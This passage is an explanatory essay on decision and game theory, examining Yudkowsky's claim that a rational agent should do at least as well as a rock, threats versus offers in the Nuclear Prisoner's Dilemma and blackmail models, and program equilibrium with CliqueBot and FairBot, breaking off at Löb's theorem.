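# Should a Rational Agent Ever Do Worse Than a Rock? Dominance, Threats and Self-Modification in Decision Theory

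## The claim and how to compare an agent with a rock

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning anything that has preferences and can act on them, ought to choose. Game theory covers cases where the outcome also depends on what others choose. Theorists in both fields usually judge a choice by its expected payoff, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. They agree on this measure but reach opposite conclusions in some simple cases, such as whether to repay a debt once the lender can no longer collect it, or whether to give in to someone who threatens to hurt both parties.

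Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that a rational agent "should always do at least as well for itself as a rock". A rock here is anything that behaves the same way regardless of what the other side is or does. He allows an exception when another agent wants to punish particular decision algorithms and will do so even if doing so leaves it worse off. He concludes that an agent gains from being built with the capacity to respond to mutually beneficial trade offers, but not from the capacity to respond to threats.

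The passage reached a wider public through LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded. On 12 May 2025 the user CronoDAS quoted it there in a question, *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*, and explained that Yudkowsky had written it "in a place where I can't ask a follow-up question". The place was the discussion of *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, a November 2024 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten about whether to vote for a worse candidate to punish a better one. CronoDAS probably couldn't ask there because the post was for subscribers only, as Alexander noted in *Open Thread 355*. The claim therefore comes from an informal exchange and not from a paper. In the post itself, Alexander quotes Yudkowsky as relying on theorems that "seem like they ought to be proven someday".

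### Why a rock sets a minimum

A policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation that may arise. A rock's policy is about as simple as a policy can be, since it ignores the other side, and following it takes almost no effort or cleverness. Suppose an agent with an elaborate way of deciding earns less than a rock would have earned in its place. The agent could earn what the rock earns by doing what the rock does, so it loses payoff by keeping its elaborate method.

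Let $V(x, c)$ stand for the expected payoff of $x$ when $x$ occupies one seat in a game and the counterpart $c$ occupies the other. For an agent $A$, the standard is then

$$V(A, c) \ge V(r, c) \quad \text{for every rock } r,$$

whenever $c$ does not fall under the exception. Yudkowsky wrote "a rock" without specifying which. "Every rock" is the demanding reading, and his argument supports it, because one rock's policy is as cheap to follow as another's.

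The argument also requires that the agent be able to follow the policy, however simple it is. A driver may resolve never to give way at a junction but still brake when a lorry comes. Some agents can avoid this problem by commitment, which means fixing their later behaviour in advance so that it no longer depends on what is best at the time. Others can use self-modification to change their own decision rule. An agent that can do neither may see that a rock would earn more and still be unable to act like one.

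The agent must also know which rock to copy. One reader of *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, a LessWrong post that attacks Yudkowsky's view, compared this kind of reasoning to calling a lottery ticket the more rational purchase because it is the winning ticket. For every lottery there is some rock that buys the winning number, and an agent could copy it for the price of a ticket, but nobody can do so on purpose without knowing the number in advance.

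Finally, the counterpart has to treat the copy as it would have treated the original. Write $A_r$ for the agent after it has decided to behave like the rock $r$. The argument needs

$$V(A_r, c) = V(r, c),$$

and this can fail. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* describes a game in which two players each claim part of ten dollars and get nothing if their claims add up to more than ten. One player is willing to take a single dollar when it faces a rock that simply has "$9" painted on it, but it refuses to settle with anyone who turned into such a rock in order to exploit that willingness. The natural rock gets nine dollars. The copy, whose behaviour is identical, gets nothing. A reader objected that this is not a fair problem, that is, one whose payoffs depend on what an agent does or would do and not on the procedure by which it decides. Perhaps so, but then the argument from cheap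 imitation holds only where the counterpart does not care how its opponent came to be a rock, and Yudkowsky's one-sentence version leaves that condition out.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and two bad rocks

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a numerical example to test this on. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered the game in 1950, and Albert W. Tucker named it (Hofstadter, 1983, *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*). Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

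A best response is the choice that pays a player most, given what the other player does. Here defecting is the best response to either move, since 5 beats 3 against a cooperator and 1 beats 0 against a defector. Game theorists say that defecting *dominates* cooperating: it never does worse and sometimes does better. (Yudkowsky's own essay *The True Prisoner’s Dilemma* has 2 each for mutual defection instead of 1, which makes no difference to the dominance.)

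An "always defect" rock would be the best thing to be if the other player's move never depended on one's own policy. But it may depend on that policy when one is transparent, meaning that others can read one's policy or character correctly. For example, a "matcher" reads its opponent's policy before the game and makes whatever move the opponent is going to make. The matcher's opponent receives the following payoffs.

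| In the seat | Against a "defect" rock | Against a "cooperate" rock | Against a matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cooperate" rock | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| "Defect" rock | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent that recognises its counterpart and acts on it | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Each rock does worse than the other against some counterpart. The "cooperate" rock earns 0 against a "defect" rock, where defecting would have earned 1. The "defect" rock earns 1 against a matcher, where cooperating would have earned 3. So the policy "always defect" does not dominate "always cooperate" across counterparts, even though the move "defect" dominates "cooperate" when the other side's move is held fixed. The agent in the bottom row does as well as the better rock in every column, so it dominates both. Yudkowsky thinks rationality should produce this sort of agent.

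Whether a rational agent does worse than a rock depends on the theory of rationality. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the standard academic view, an agent should choose the act whose causal effects it expects to be best. A CDT agent that meets a matcher reasons that the matcher has already finished reading, so nothing the agent does now can change the matcher's move. Defecting has the higher payoff either way, so the agent defects. The matcher predicted this and defects too. The agent earns 1, while a "cooperate" rock in its place would have earned 3.

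Logical decision theory (LDT), the family of views that Yudkowsky favours, includes functional and updateless decision theory. An LDT agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. This includes the matcher's reading, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, which gives the agent 3, and mutual defection, which gives it 1. The agent therefore cooperates.

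Everyone accepts the numbers here, but CDT's defenders can dispute whether the comparison measures rationality. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical discussion of Yudkowsky's work with Nate Soares, identifies their guiding idea as the view that the rationality of a pattern of behaviour depends on how good the pattern is for the agent. A defender of CDT can answer that the "cooperate" rock earned more because the matcher treated it better, and that the CDT agent made the best of a worse position, but anyone who accepts the rock standard has already rejected that answer.

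CDT's defenders have another reply. If the agent can commit itself *before* the matcher reads it, CDT recommends committing to cooperate, because the commitment causes the matcher to cooperate. Yudkowsky grants in *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* that one can get something equivalent to LDT by imagining a CDT agent that wants a good reputation and so always acts as LDT recommends. But he objects to describing LDT itself in terms of commitments. He says an LDT agent works out the right act in a single step and needs nothing to bind it.

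### Worse than which rock, and as of when

The inequality above makes a same-seat comparison between what an agent earned and what a rock would have earned in its place against the same counterpart. This is easily confused with asking whether the agent earned more than its *opponent*, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the "defect" rock never earns less than its opponent, because every game it plays ends 5 to 0 or 1 to 1, but it fails the same-seat comparison against a matcher by 2 points. In the ten-dollar game, a player that claims one dollar against a rock that claims nine earns eight dollars less than the rock, yet nothing else in that seat could have earned more. One reader of *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* made this correction to the post, asking that a rational agent play as well as "any other agent in your place" and not as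 well as its opponent.

A different slide concerns the choice of rock. Written with a single known $c$, the inequality takes for granted that the agent knows whom it faces. Suppose instead that it cannot tell a "defect" rock from a matcher and thinks the two equally likely. Always cooperating earns 0 or 3, which averages 1.5. Always defecting earns 1 in either case. Cooperating is the better policy (it is better as long as the chance of a matcher exceeds one third), and half the time it will turn out worse than what a "defect" rock would have earned. In symbols, with $p(c)$ for the probability of each counterpart, a reasonable demand on the agent is

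$$\sum_c p(c)\,V(A,c) \;\ge\; \max_r \sum_c p(c)\,V(r,c),$$

where the right-hand side is 1.5. If one picks the best rock separately for each counterpart after learning which one turned up, the mark rises to

$$\sum_c p(c)\,\max_r V(r,c) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3) = 2,$$

and no agent that is ignorant of its counterpart can reach it. Players who meet many times can do something about hindsight, because they learn as they go. In a single game they cannot.

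Decision theorists have an older version of this distinction. *Decision Theory FAQ* uses an example from a textbook by Peterson about King Carl of Sweden, who in 1700 attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own force of 8,000. He won because an unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians. The attack was "right" because it turned out best, but irrational because Carl had no good reason to expect that it would. A rock with "attack" written on it would have done as well as Carl, but it would be odd to judge a more cautious king by that result.

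The right choice is harder to settle when information arrives in the middle of a problem. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* discusses a case known as Bomb, in which an agent must take one of two transparent boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and the right box is harmless but costs a fee. A predictor placed the bomb because it predicted that the agent would take the right box. If it had predicted that the agent would take the left box, it would have put no bomb there. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, even though the agent can see the bomb.

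Before anyone looks into the boxes, a "left" rock has better prospects than a "right" rock, because it will almost certainly find no bomb and save the fee. Once the bomb is visible, the "right" rock pays the small fee and lives, while the "left" rock dies. An agent that follows functional decision theory therefore matches the best rock if we evaluate them before the bomb is visible, but does catastrophically worse than the "right" rock if we evaluate them afterwards. An argument for LDT that uses the rock standard must compute $V$ from before the bomb is visible, which is a substantive choice that critics of LDT reject.

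### Offers, warnings and threats

Yudkowsky's conclusion about design depends on being able to tell an offer from a threat. Offers are the easier case. Two players who both defect earn 1 each. If one can credibly propose "I will cooperate if you will", both can earn 3, but a "defect" rock cannot accept the proposal.

A threat is a declared intention to do something costly to both sides unless the other complies, whereas carrying out a warning costs only the other side. A matcher that announces "if you defect, I will defect" is giving a warning, because against a defector it earns 1 by defecting and would earn 0 by cooperating. It would treat a rock the same way, so turning into a rock offers no protection from it.

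Yudkowsky comes close to treating this as the test for a threat. *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* discusses a group of Muslim voters in Michigan who backed Donald Trump in 2024 out of anger at the Biden administration's support for Israel, though they understood that Trump supported Israel even more. Yudkowsky thought this looked like a threat against Kamala Harris, because the group would have had no reason to harm its own cause this way if Harris had been as unresponsive as a rock. Asking for a change of policy in exchange for votes would have been an offer. In the discussion under the post, he added that people who stand to profit from a bargain want the meeting to happen and will help arrange it, while the target of extortion would rather it never happened.

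The test needs a baseline for what each side would have done otherwise. Yudkowsky suggests using what both would do if they had never heard of each other, but he admits that the concept is "not theoretically solid". In his own example, if the voters would by default have supported Harris as the lesser evil, then even staying at home hurts both sides relative to the baseline, so abstention is also a threat. Yet he proposed that voters could acceptably bargain by pairing votes for Harris and Trump so that they cancel out, which is much like abstaining.

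The minimum standard does not by itself imply that an agent should ignore threats. The inequality covers every rock, including one that always complies. Against someone who punishes everyone who refuses, that rock earns more than one that always refuses, so an agent that must do at least as well as any rock should comply. Yudkowsky reaches the opposite advice by adding the premise that the threatener makes threats only because it predicts that its target will yield, and would not bother to threaten a rock. If that is true, a policy of refusing prevents the threat from being made.

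*Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* challenges this premise with a threatener that punishes even rocks to keep its other victims obedient. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* raised the worry in a more general form. The target and the threatener both appear to choose between strategies that depend on the other side's strategy and strategies that don't, and it is unclear why only the target should get to choose the second kind.

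The exception may not help here. In a separate comment, CronoDAS imagines a threatener that expects to meet mostly CDT agents who give in, and that considers the risk of nuclear war with an occasional rock worth taking. This threatener is willing to accept a loss to carry out its threat, but it punishes refusal whatever reasoning produced it, and does not target any particular decision algorithm. On the literal wording, the exception does not apply, and the defiant agent has done worse than a compliant rock. One could broaden the exception to include every threatener willing to accept such a loss, but then the standard would no longer cover most of the threats an agent might want advice about.

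## The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma: ignoring threats

Yudkowsky illustrated his advice about threats with a Prisoner's Dilemma that has a third option. As *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* quotes him, each player can cooperate, defect or press Nuke, and if either presses Nuke, both get -100. With the earlier payoffs for the other moves, the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first).

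| | Cooperate | Defect | Nuke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | -100, -100 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | -100, -100 |
| Nuke | -100, -100 | -100, -100 | -100, -100 |

Nobody would press Nuke for its own sake, because defecting is never worse and is usually better by more than 100 points. The option matters only because a player can threaten to use it. For example, one player might announce, "Cooperate while I defect, or I press Nuke." The threat is credible because the players in Yudkowsky's version are either programs that can read each other's code or politicians with a record of doing what they say. The target gets 0 by cooperating and -100 by doing anything else, so it cooperates and the threatener gets 5.

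Suppose the target is replaced by a "defect" rock. The threatener knows that the rock will defect whatever anyone announces, so it can get 0 by cooperating, 1 by defecting or -100 by pressing Nuke. It defects, and the rock gets 1. This is one point more than the agent that understood the threat and responded to it.

The agent's last step was right, because 0 is better than -100. Its problem is that the threatener could predict it would give in, which made the threat worth issuing. This is why Yudkowsky talks about *capacity*. Intending to stand firm doesn't protect an agent that would yield under pressure, because the threatener predicts what the agent would actually do.

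But he wants the agent to be like a rock only in ignoring threats. Suppose the threatener can bargain as well as threaten, and the target ignores threats but cooperates with anyone who will cooperate in return. The threatener gets -100 from threatening this target, 1 from defecting and 3 from a deal, so it makes the deal.

| Target's policy | Threatener's best response | Target gets | Threatener gets |
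|---|---|---|---|
| Yields to threats | Threaten, then defect | 0 | 5 |
| "Defect" rock | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Ignores threats, accepts mutual cooperation | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |

The whole argument depends on the middle column. In each row, the threatener is assumed to learn the target's policy first and then choose its best response. If the threatener has already committed to pressing Nuke against anyone who refuses, the bottom two rows both become -100.

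### The Countess and the Baron

The argument is much older than Yudkowsky's 2024 comment. *The Blackmail Equation*, a 2010 LessWrong post, describes a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The Countess of Rectitude has had an affair with Baron Chastity, who threatens to reveal it unless she pays him. Revealing the affair costs each of them 100, and paying moves 10 from her to him.

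The Countess can only pay or not pay. The Baron chooses a tactic, which is a response to each thing she might do, and he has four of them:

- He stays silent whatever she does. She doesn't pay, and both get 0.
- He reveals the affair only if she pays. She doesn't pay, and both get 0.
- He reveals it whatever she does. She doesn't pay, and both get -100.
- He reveals it only if she doesn't pay. She compares -10 with -100 and pays, so he gets 10.

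The Baron does best with the last tactic, blackmail. How much he would lose by revealing the affair doesn't matter, because he expects never to have to do it. He could also threaten to burn down his palace and kill his dogs without changing the calculation.

A sequel from 10 March 2010 put the couple in a Prisoner's Dilemma with nuclear bombs. The payoffs were the same as above, except that Nuke was infinitely bad. Without the bombs, the Baron's best tactic is to copy whatever the Countess does, which leads her to cooperate and earns them 3 each. With the bombs, he can insist that she cooperate while he defects. Without either of them using a bomb, his payoff rises from 3 to 5 and hers falls from 3 to 0.

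The Baron wins in these models because of what *The Blackmail Equation* calls a "superior epistemic vantage". He chooses his tactic by working out how the Countess would react to it, while she treats his tactic as fixed. Readers immediately objected. One asked what would stop the Countess from having committed herself never to respond to blackmail, and another answered that whoever commits first wins. A third commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, since he refers to his own remarks at the workshop, said that the model showed only that a Countess with a particular design can be blackmailed, and was never meant to show that every Countess can be. He added that she could also decide not to pay regardless of what the Baron does. He thought the most likely resolution was "respond to offers, not to threats".

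That slogan is not yet a decision procedure. The post's author replied that nobody had an algorithm that reliably behaved this way. The problem seems to have still been open more than a decade later, when a reader of Mikhail Samin's post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* asked for a version of LDT formal enough to derive such results, and someone recalled hearing Yudkowsky say at a party that this was an open problem.

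One of the 2010 commenters tried to write the rule out more carefully. Under this version, the Countess should refuse to pay anyone who would have left a committed refuser alone. She should pay a blackmailer who would have gone ahead anyway, unless he became that way because she makes this exception. The rule is convoluted, but it needs something like that last condition. Otherwise, a blackmailer could get paid by making himself indifferent to whether his victims would give in.

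### A threatener who nukes rocks

The threatener in CronoDAS's 2025 reply does almost exactly this. It punishes even rocks, losing 100 each time, to keep its other victims obedient. CronoDAS compares the result to Hawk/Dove, a game in which standing firm is best if the other side gives way and disastrous if it doesn't. The threatener is now itself a rock that always plays Hawk, so the sensible response is to play Dove.

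CronoDAS doesn't calculate whether the threatener comes out ahead, but the payoffs are enough to work it out. Let $p$ be the share of "defect" rocks among the victims, and suppose that all the others yield. A threatener who nukes every refuser earns on average

$$5(1-p) - 100p = 5 - 105p.$$

A threatener who makes the same demand but simply defects against rocks earns

$$5(1-p) + 1\cdot p = 5 - 4p.$$

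If it gave up threats altogether and everyone defected, it would earn 1.

| Share of rocks | Nuke every refuser | Spare the rocks | Mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1 |
| 1% | 3.95 | 4.96 | 1 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 4.84 | 1 |
| 10% | -5.50 | 4.60 | 1 |

Nuking every refuser is better than mutual defection only if $5 - 105p > 1$, which means $p$ must be below 4/105, or about 3.8%. For any fixed share of rocks above zero, nuking refusers is worse than sparing them, so the policy can be better than sparing them only if it reduces that share.

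Write $p_s$ for the share of rocks when the threatener spares them and $p_n$ for the share when it nukes them. Nuking is the better policy if

$$5 - 105p_n > 5 - 4p_s, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p_s > 26.25\,p_n.$$

The threatener must therefore cut the share of rocks more than 26-fold. If a quarter of its victims would be rocks under the lenient policy, fewer than 1 in 100 can be rocks under the harsh one. The required cut is so large because each explosion leaves the threatener 101 points worse off than sparing the rock would, while each victim who yields instead of refusing gains it only 4 points. To break even, it needs each explosion to make more than 25 other victims yield.

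Whether explosions ever have that much influence depends on who is watching and how much they learn from it, which is a question for models of reputation. *Factors of extortion scenarios* discusses the question informally and concludes that the signal sent by carrying out a threat probably hurts the threatener in most cases, though this is "far from clear". The signal can also help him, because it shows that he is ruthless and makes his later threats more credible. A member of the mafia might gain authority this way. The 26-fold requirement fits the overall judgement when the threatener loses 100 by playing Nuke. If he lost only 2 by punishing a refuser, the requirement would be much easier to meet, at less than a 2-fold reduction.

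A threatener may also adopt a losing policy because it expects to gain from it. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni makes the general point that a conflict that leaves everyone worse off can still have looked like a good risk beforehand to an agent with extreme preferences or unusual beliefs about its opponents. A threatener that thinks 1% of its victims are rocks, when the true figure is 10%, expects to earn 3.95 per victim but actually loses 5.50, and the rocks are still harmed. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he thinks people infer this too quickly from the fact that conflict is wasteful.

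### Two stable populations

A victim has to do a similar calculation. Let $n$ be the chance that the threatener it meets will nuke a refuser. A "defect" rock gets 1 if the threatener spares it and -100 otherwise, which averages

$$(1-n) - 100n = 1 - 101n.$$

Yielding gets 0, so refusing is better only if $n$ is below 1/101, or slightly less than 1%. This threshold is the same whether the threatener presses Nuke to frighten other victims or because it mistook the rock for an agent that would yield.

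Together, the two sides' choices can produce two self-sustaining situations. In one, nearly all victims yield and the threatener nukes the few who don't. A victim who turns into a rock goes from 0 to -100, so nobody wants to do it alone. The threatener would save 101 points by sparing an occasional rock, but if the other victims saw this and started refusing, its income could fall from nearly 5 per victim to 1. The situation lasts as long as the threatener expects the others to notice if it spares a rock.

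In the other, nearly all victims are rocks and the threatener spares them. Nobody gains by changing strategy here either. A victim who begins to yield sees their payoff fall from 1 to 0. A threatener who begins to nuke refusers sees its payoff fall from 1 to nearly -100 per victim, and it would have to keep nuking them until almost the whole population had begun to yield.

Yudkowsky's argument is correct in the population of rocks, and CronoDAS's reply in the population that yields. The payoffs don't determine which population an agent will be in, but they do show that in either one, a small group acting together could change the other side's best choice. If 4% of the victims became rocks together, the threatener would earn more by giving up, though it would first nuke some of them. If a little over 1% of threateners began to nuke refusers at a loss, yielding would become the better choice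 for every victim who couldn't tell those threateners from the rest.

Accepting offers, the half of Yudkowsky's advice that gets less attention, makes threats less profitable and refusal more worthwhile. If everyone is willing to cooperate with a cooperator, a threatener who stops threatening earns 3 per victim instead of 1. Nuking refusers is then worthwhile only if $5 - 105p > 3$, so it becomes unprofitable once about 1.9% of victims refuse. A refuser now gets 3 whenever the threatener gives up on threats, so refusing is the better choice up to $n = 3/103$, or about 2.9%.

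### Yielding most of the time

A target doesn't have to refuse every time to make threats unprofitable. Samin recommends that it yield with a probability just low enough that the threatener would have done better without the threat. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, a target that yields with probability $y$ gives the threatener

$$5y - 100(1-y) = 105y - 100,$$

which is less than the 1 point from mutual defection if $y$ is below 101/105, or about 96.2%. The target needs to refuse only 3.8% of the time. This is the same 3.8% as before, because it makes no difference to the threatener's average whether one victim in 26 is a rock or every victim refuses once in 26 times.

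If a threat comes anyway, this target loses 3.8 points on average, while a "defect" rock loses 100. The two do equally well against a threatener who checks the target's policy first and threatens only when it would gain by doing so. So this policy seems much better than being a rock, at least where there is some chance of meeting a threatener who can't be deterred. It also fits badly with Yudkowsky's wording, because the target has the capacity to yield and does so 96 times out of 100. But its policy still makes threatening it not worthwhile, which is what his argument relied on.

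The method requires the target to know roughly what the threatener stands to gain and lose. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about this to refuse outright. If the threatener also values the example that an explosion sets for its other victims, its real loss is smaller than 100, so the target has to refuse more often. The target also has to randomize visibly, and if the random choice is to refuse, it has to do so knowing that it will get -100.

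### What the exception leaves standing

The literal wording of Yudkowsky's exception doesn't cover a threatener who nukes everyone who refuses, rocks included, so the same-seat comparison counts against defiance. Facing that threatener, a defiant agent gets -100 and a "cooperate" rock gets 0. An agent that yields to a threatener who wouldn't nuke a rock for refusing ends up only one point behind the best rock.

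(A threatener who spared natural rocks and nuked only the agents that had *turned themselves* into rocks, much like the choosy player in the ten-dollar game, would be closer to what the exception describes.)

Even on a generous reading, where the exception covers anyone who accepts a loss to punish refusal, the claim still rules out yielding to a threatener who would have spared a rock, since the agent gets 0 where it could have had 1. It also rules out turning down mutual cooperation in favour of mutual defection, and cooperating with something that will defect regardless. These are reasonable things to rule out, but the agent can't always tell when it is breaking the rule. A threatener who spares rocks and one who nukes them make the same announcement, so an agent that has heard only the announcement doesn't know whether the exception applies.

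It makes more sense to drop the exception and average over the threateners the agent might face, as with the unknown counterparts in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. If 0.5% of threateners nuke refusers, a "defect" rock expects to earn about 0.5, so an agent that always yields falls below the standard. If 5% do, the rock expects to lose about 4, and an agent that always refuses falls below the standard instead. The standard still holds in this form, but whether an agent should lack the capacity to yield now depends on how many threateners would nuke a rock.

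A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that the number will be close to zero among sophisticated agents. If all the potential victims are committed to refusing, nuking some of them won't persuade the others to give in, and a threatener who understands this won't start. DiGiovanni doubts the step from "my policy is to refuse" to "the threatener will choose its best response to my policy", because the threatener may have decided not to adapt for the same reason the refuser did.

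### What counts as a threat

Yudkowsky tests whether something is a threat by asking whether the other side would do the costly thing to a rock. This test breaks down for a threatener who nukes rocks. By that standard, its announcement isn't a threat to anyone and is more like a forecast of bad weather, to which a sensible agent adapts.

Samin closes this gap by widening the test. He counts a player as making a threat if it makes itself unresponsive because it expects *some* possible agents to give way, even if it made no prediction about the particular agent it is facing. The test is then what the player would do in a world where nobody gave way. The threatener who nukes rocks would earn -100 per victim in that world and would stop, so it counts as a threatener again.

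Rent is an easy case for the wider test. A commenter on Samin's post pointed out that anyone who ignores all "threats" will soon ignore "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". Samin agreed that this isn't a threat in his sense. A landlord evicts a tenant who doesn't pay so that he can let the flat to someone who will, and he would do the same if the tenant were a rock. The case is harder if there is a slump and nobody else wants the flat, but the landlord evicts the tenant at a loss so that the other tenants in the building keep paying. He is then doing on a small scale what CronoDAS's threatener does with bombs. The tenant gets the same letter in both cases, so he can't use it to tell them apart.

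Taxes are harder still. Jailing someone for not paying costs the government money and brings in nothing from the prisoner, so the purpose is largely to keep everyone else paying. Samin calls taxes "somewhat threat-shaped". One of his readers argued that a smart person shouldn't ignore the threat of punishment, because the state has an interest in punishing people as an example to others. Samin answered that a society made up mostly of smart people would overthrow an unfair government rather than give in. I think they are describing different populations, since Samin assumes that most people are smart and his reader doesn't.

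The reader is imagining one person who refuses to pay while others pay, whereas Samin is imagining a population that refuses together. Samin also thought that most people want taxes collected, because good governments provide something in return. That reason bears on whether the demand is fair, not on whether the state would jail a rock.

Every version of the test also needs a baseline, and Yudkowsky's is not the only candidate. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, another LessWrong discussion, suggested asking what the other player would do if it did not think its opponent could respond to incentives. Another commenter considered the hawk-dove game with mutual peace as the default. Playing Hawk is then blackmail, because it leaves the other player worse off than the default, and when both play Hawk, each is blackmailing the other. But mutual peace is not an equilibrium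 of that game. Each player would abandon it unprompted, so it is a strange choice for what would have happened anyway.

*semi open thread blackmail* has an example in which two natural baselines disagree. Agent A is selling a car to agent B, and their contract doesn't specify the colour. Black paint costs £1 and green paint costs £150. B much prefers black but didn't put this in the contract, since A would obviously not spend £150 painting a car he is selling for less than that. A then credibly commits to painting it green unless B pays him another £10. If the baseline is what A would have done with an unresponsive buyer, this is a threat, because he would have used black and saved £149. If the baseline is what the contract entitles B to, A has taken nothing from him and is offering him his preferred colour for £10. The example also covers the case where green is expensive, but less absurdly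 so. If green cost £2, A might have picked it on a whim, and B would have trouble telling whether A was extorting him or just liked green.

Blackmail poses a related difficulty for lawyers. *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012) contrasts the popular intuition that demanding money to keep a celebrity's secret should be a crime with the argument that information is a good one may lawfully sell. If we judge the demand by the blackmailer's legal rights, it looks like an ordinary sale. Under the rock test, the answer depends on his other options. If a newspaper would pay him for the story, he would publish it even if the celebrity were a rock that couldn't respond to his demand, so the demand is a warning. If publishing would only bring him trouble, the demand is a threat.

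Deterrence is the hardest case for the advice to ignore threats, because people who want to follow it generally want to deter attacks as well. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture given in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) treated both blackmail and deterrence as coercion, since both influence someone's choice by threats. In his game, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept or punish. The threat is hard to believe because punishing would leave the threatener worse off. A state that promises to retaliate for an attack has the same problem.

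*The Blackmail Equation* includes a deterrent of this sort. The Countess's brother, the Archduke, tells the Baron, "If you blackmail my sister, I will shoot you." Presumably he would rather not shoot anyone, and he would have no reason to say this to a rock. His announcement meets every test for a threat that the Baron's meets. Even a policy of refusing to yield is close to a threat. Once the threatener in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma has bound itself, refusing gives both players -100, while yielding would have given them 0 and 5. A target that announces its refusal in advance is saying that it will harm both sides unless the threatener drops its demand.

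One can still distinguish the Archduke from the Baron by saying that the Baron started it, or that only the Baron's demand was unfair. Both answers rely on a baseline or a standard of fairness that the other side may not share. A reader of Samin gave a current example: Russia made counter-threats whenever NATO considered expanding its aid to Ukraine, and the reader believed this kept ATACMS missiles from striking targets inside Russia for two years. A Russian official could describe the same statements as deterrence against foreign involvement in a war, and NATO's own warnings as the threats. If each side has built itself to ignore threats and carry out its deterrents, and each sees the other's deterrent as a threat, then both follow Yudkowsky's advice and both get -100.

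## Programs that read each other's code

Yudkowsky's advice is to refuse threats and accept good offers. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, accepting good offers meant cooperating with anyone who will cooperate in return. It isn't obvious how to follow that rule in a single game with simultaneous moves, since each player's move would have to depend on the other's. Game theorists have made the rule precise by letting computer programs play the game and giving each program the other's source code.

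### Cooperating with an exact copy

Suppose two people each write a program to play one round of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. Each program receives the other's code, then outputs a move. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither programmer could earn more by submitting a different program if the other program stayed the same.

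In the 1980s, Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that later writers call CliqueBot. It compares its opponent's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots therefore earn 3 each. If one programmer switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the switcher earns at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium, even though cooperating is never a best response in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

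Tennenholtz also proved that the same trick supports many other outcomes, including some very unequal ones. A player's *threat point* is the most it can get when the other player tries to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, because a "defect" rock gets at least 1 against anything. Any outcome the players can produce with their moves, including random ones, is a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least its threat point. The programs play the agreed moves if their texts match, and otherwise limit the deviator to its threat point.

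For example, the first player might always cooperate while the second cooperates only a third of the time. The first then gets

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(3) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0) = 1, \quad\text{and the second gets}\quad \tfrac{1}{3}(3) + \tfrac{2}{3}(5) \approx 4.33.$$

This is an equilibrium, but the first player earns no more than a "defect" rock would. Adding the Nuke option would lower the threat point to -100 and allow much worse outcomes. So programs that can read each other's code can make deals, but reading code doesn't settle which deal they should make. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* treats how to divide a gain as a separate problem.

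CliqueBot also has a more basic weakness. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that CliqueBot will defect against a copy of itself that differs only in a comment, a note in the code that doesn't affect what the program does. Two programmers who both want to cooperate would have to agree on every character in advance.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

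It would be better for a program to check what its opponent will do than how the opponent's code is written. A program could simulate its opponent and copy the result, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another simulation and neither program ever finishes. One solution is to cooperate without simulating with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and to simulate the opponent the rest of the time. Two such programs eventually stop and cooperate. But against a "defect" rock, this program earns $1-\varepsilon$ on average, slightly less than another such rock would earn in its place.

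*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical proof instead of simulation. The work came out of a 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its simplest program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can also prove statements about programs and proofs, because one can encode both as numbers. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property *unexploitable*.

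FairBot's move against another FairBot is harder to work out. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, since each program's move matches the other's. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, looked for sets of moves that are consistent in this way, but Barasz and colleagues objected that there are often several such sets, or none, so the method doesn't determine a program's move.

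Löb's theorem settles the matter for FairBot. Write $\Box P$ for the statement "PA proves $P$". The theorem is that

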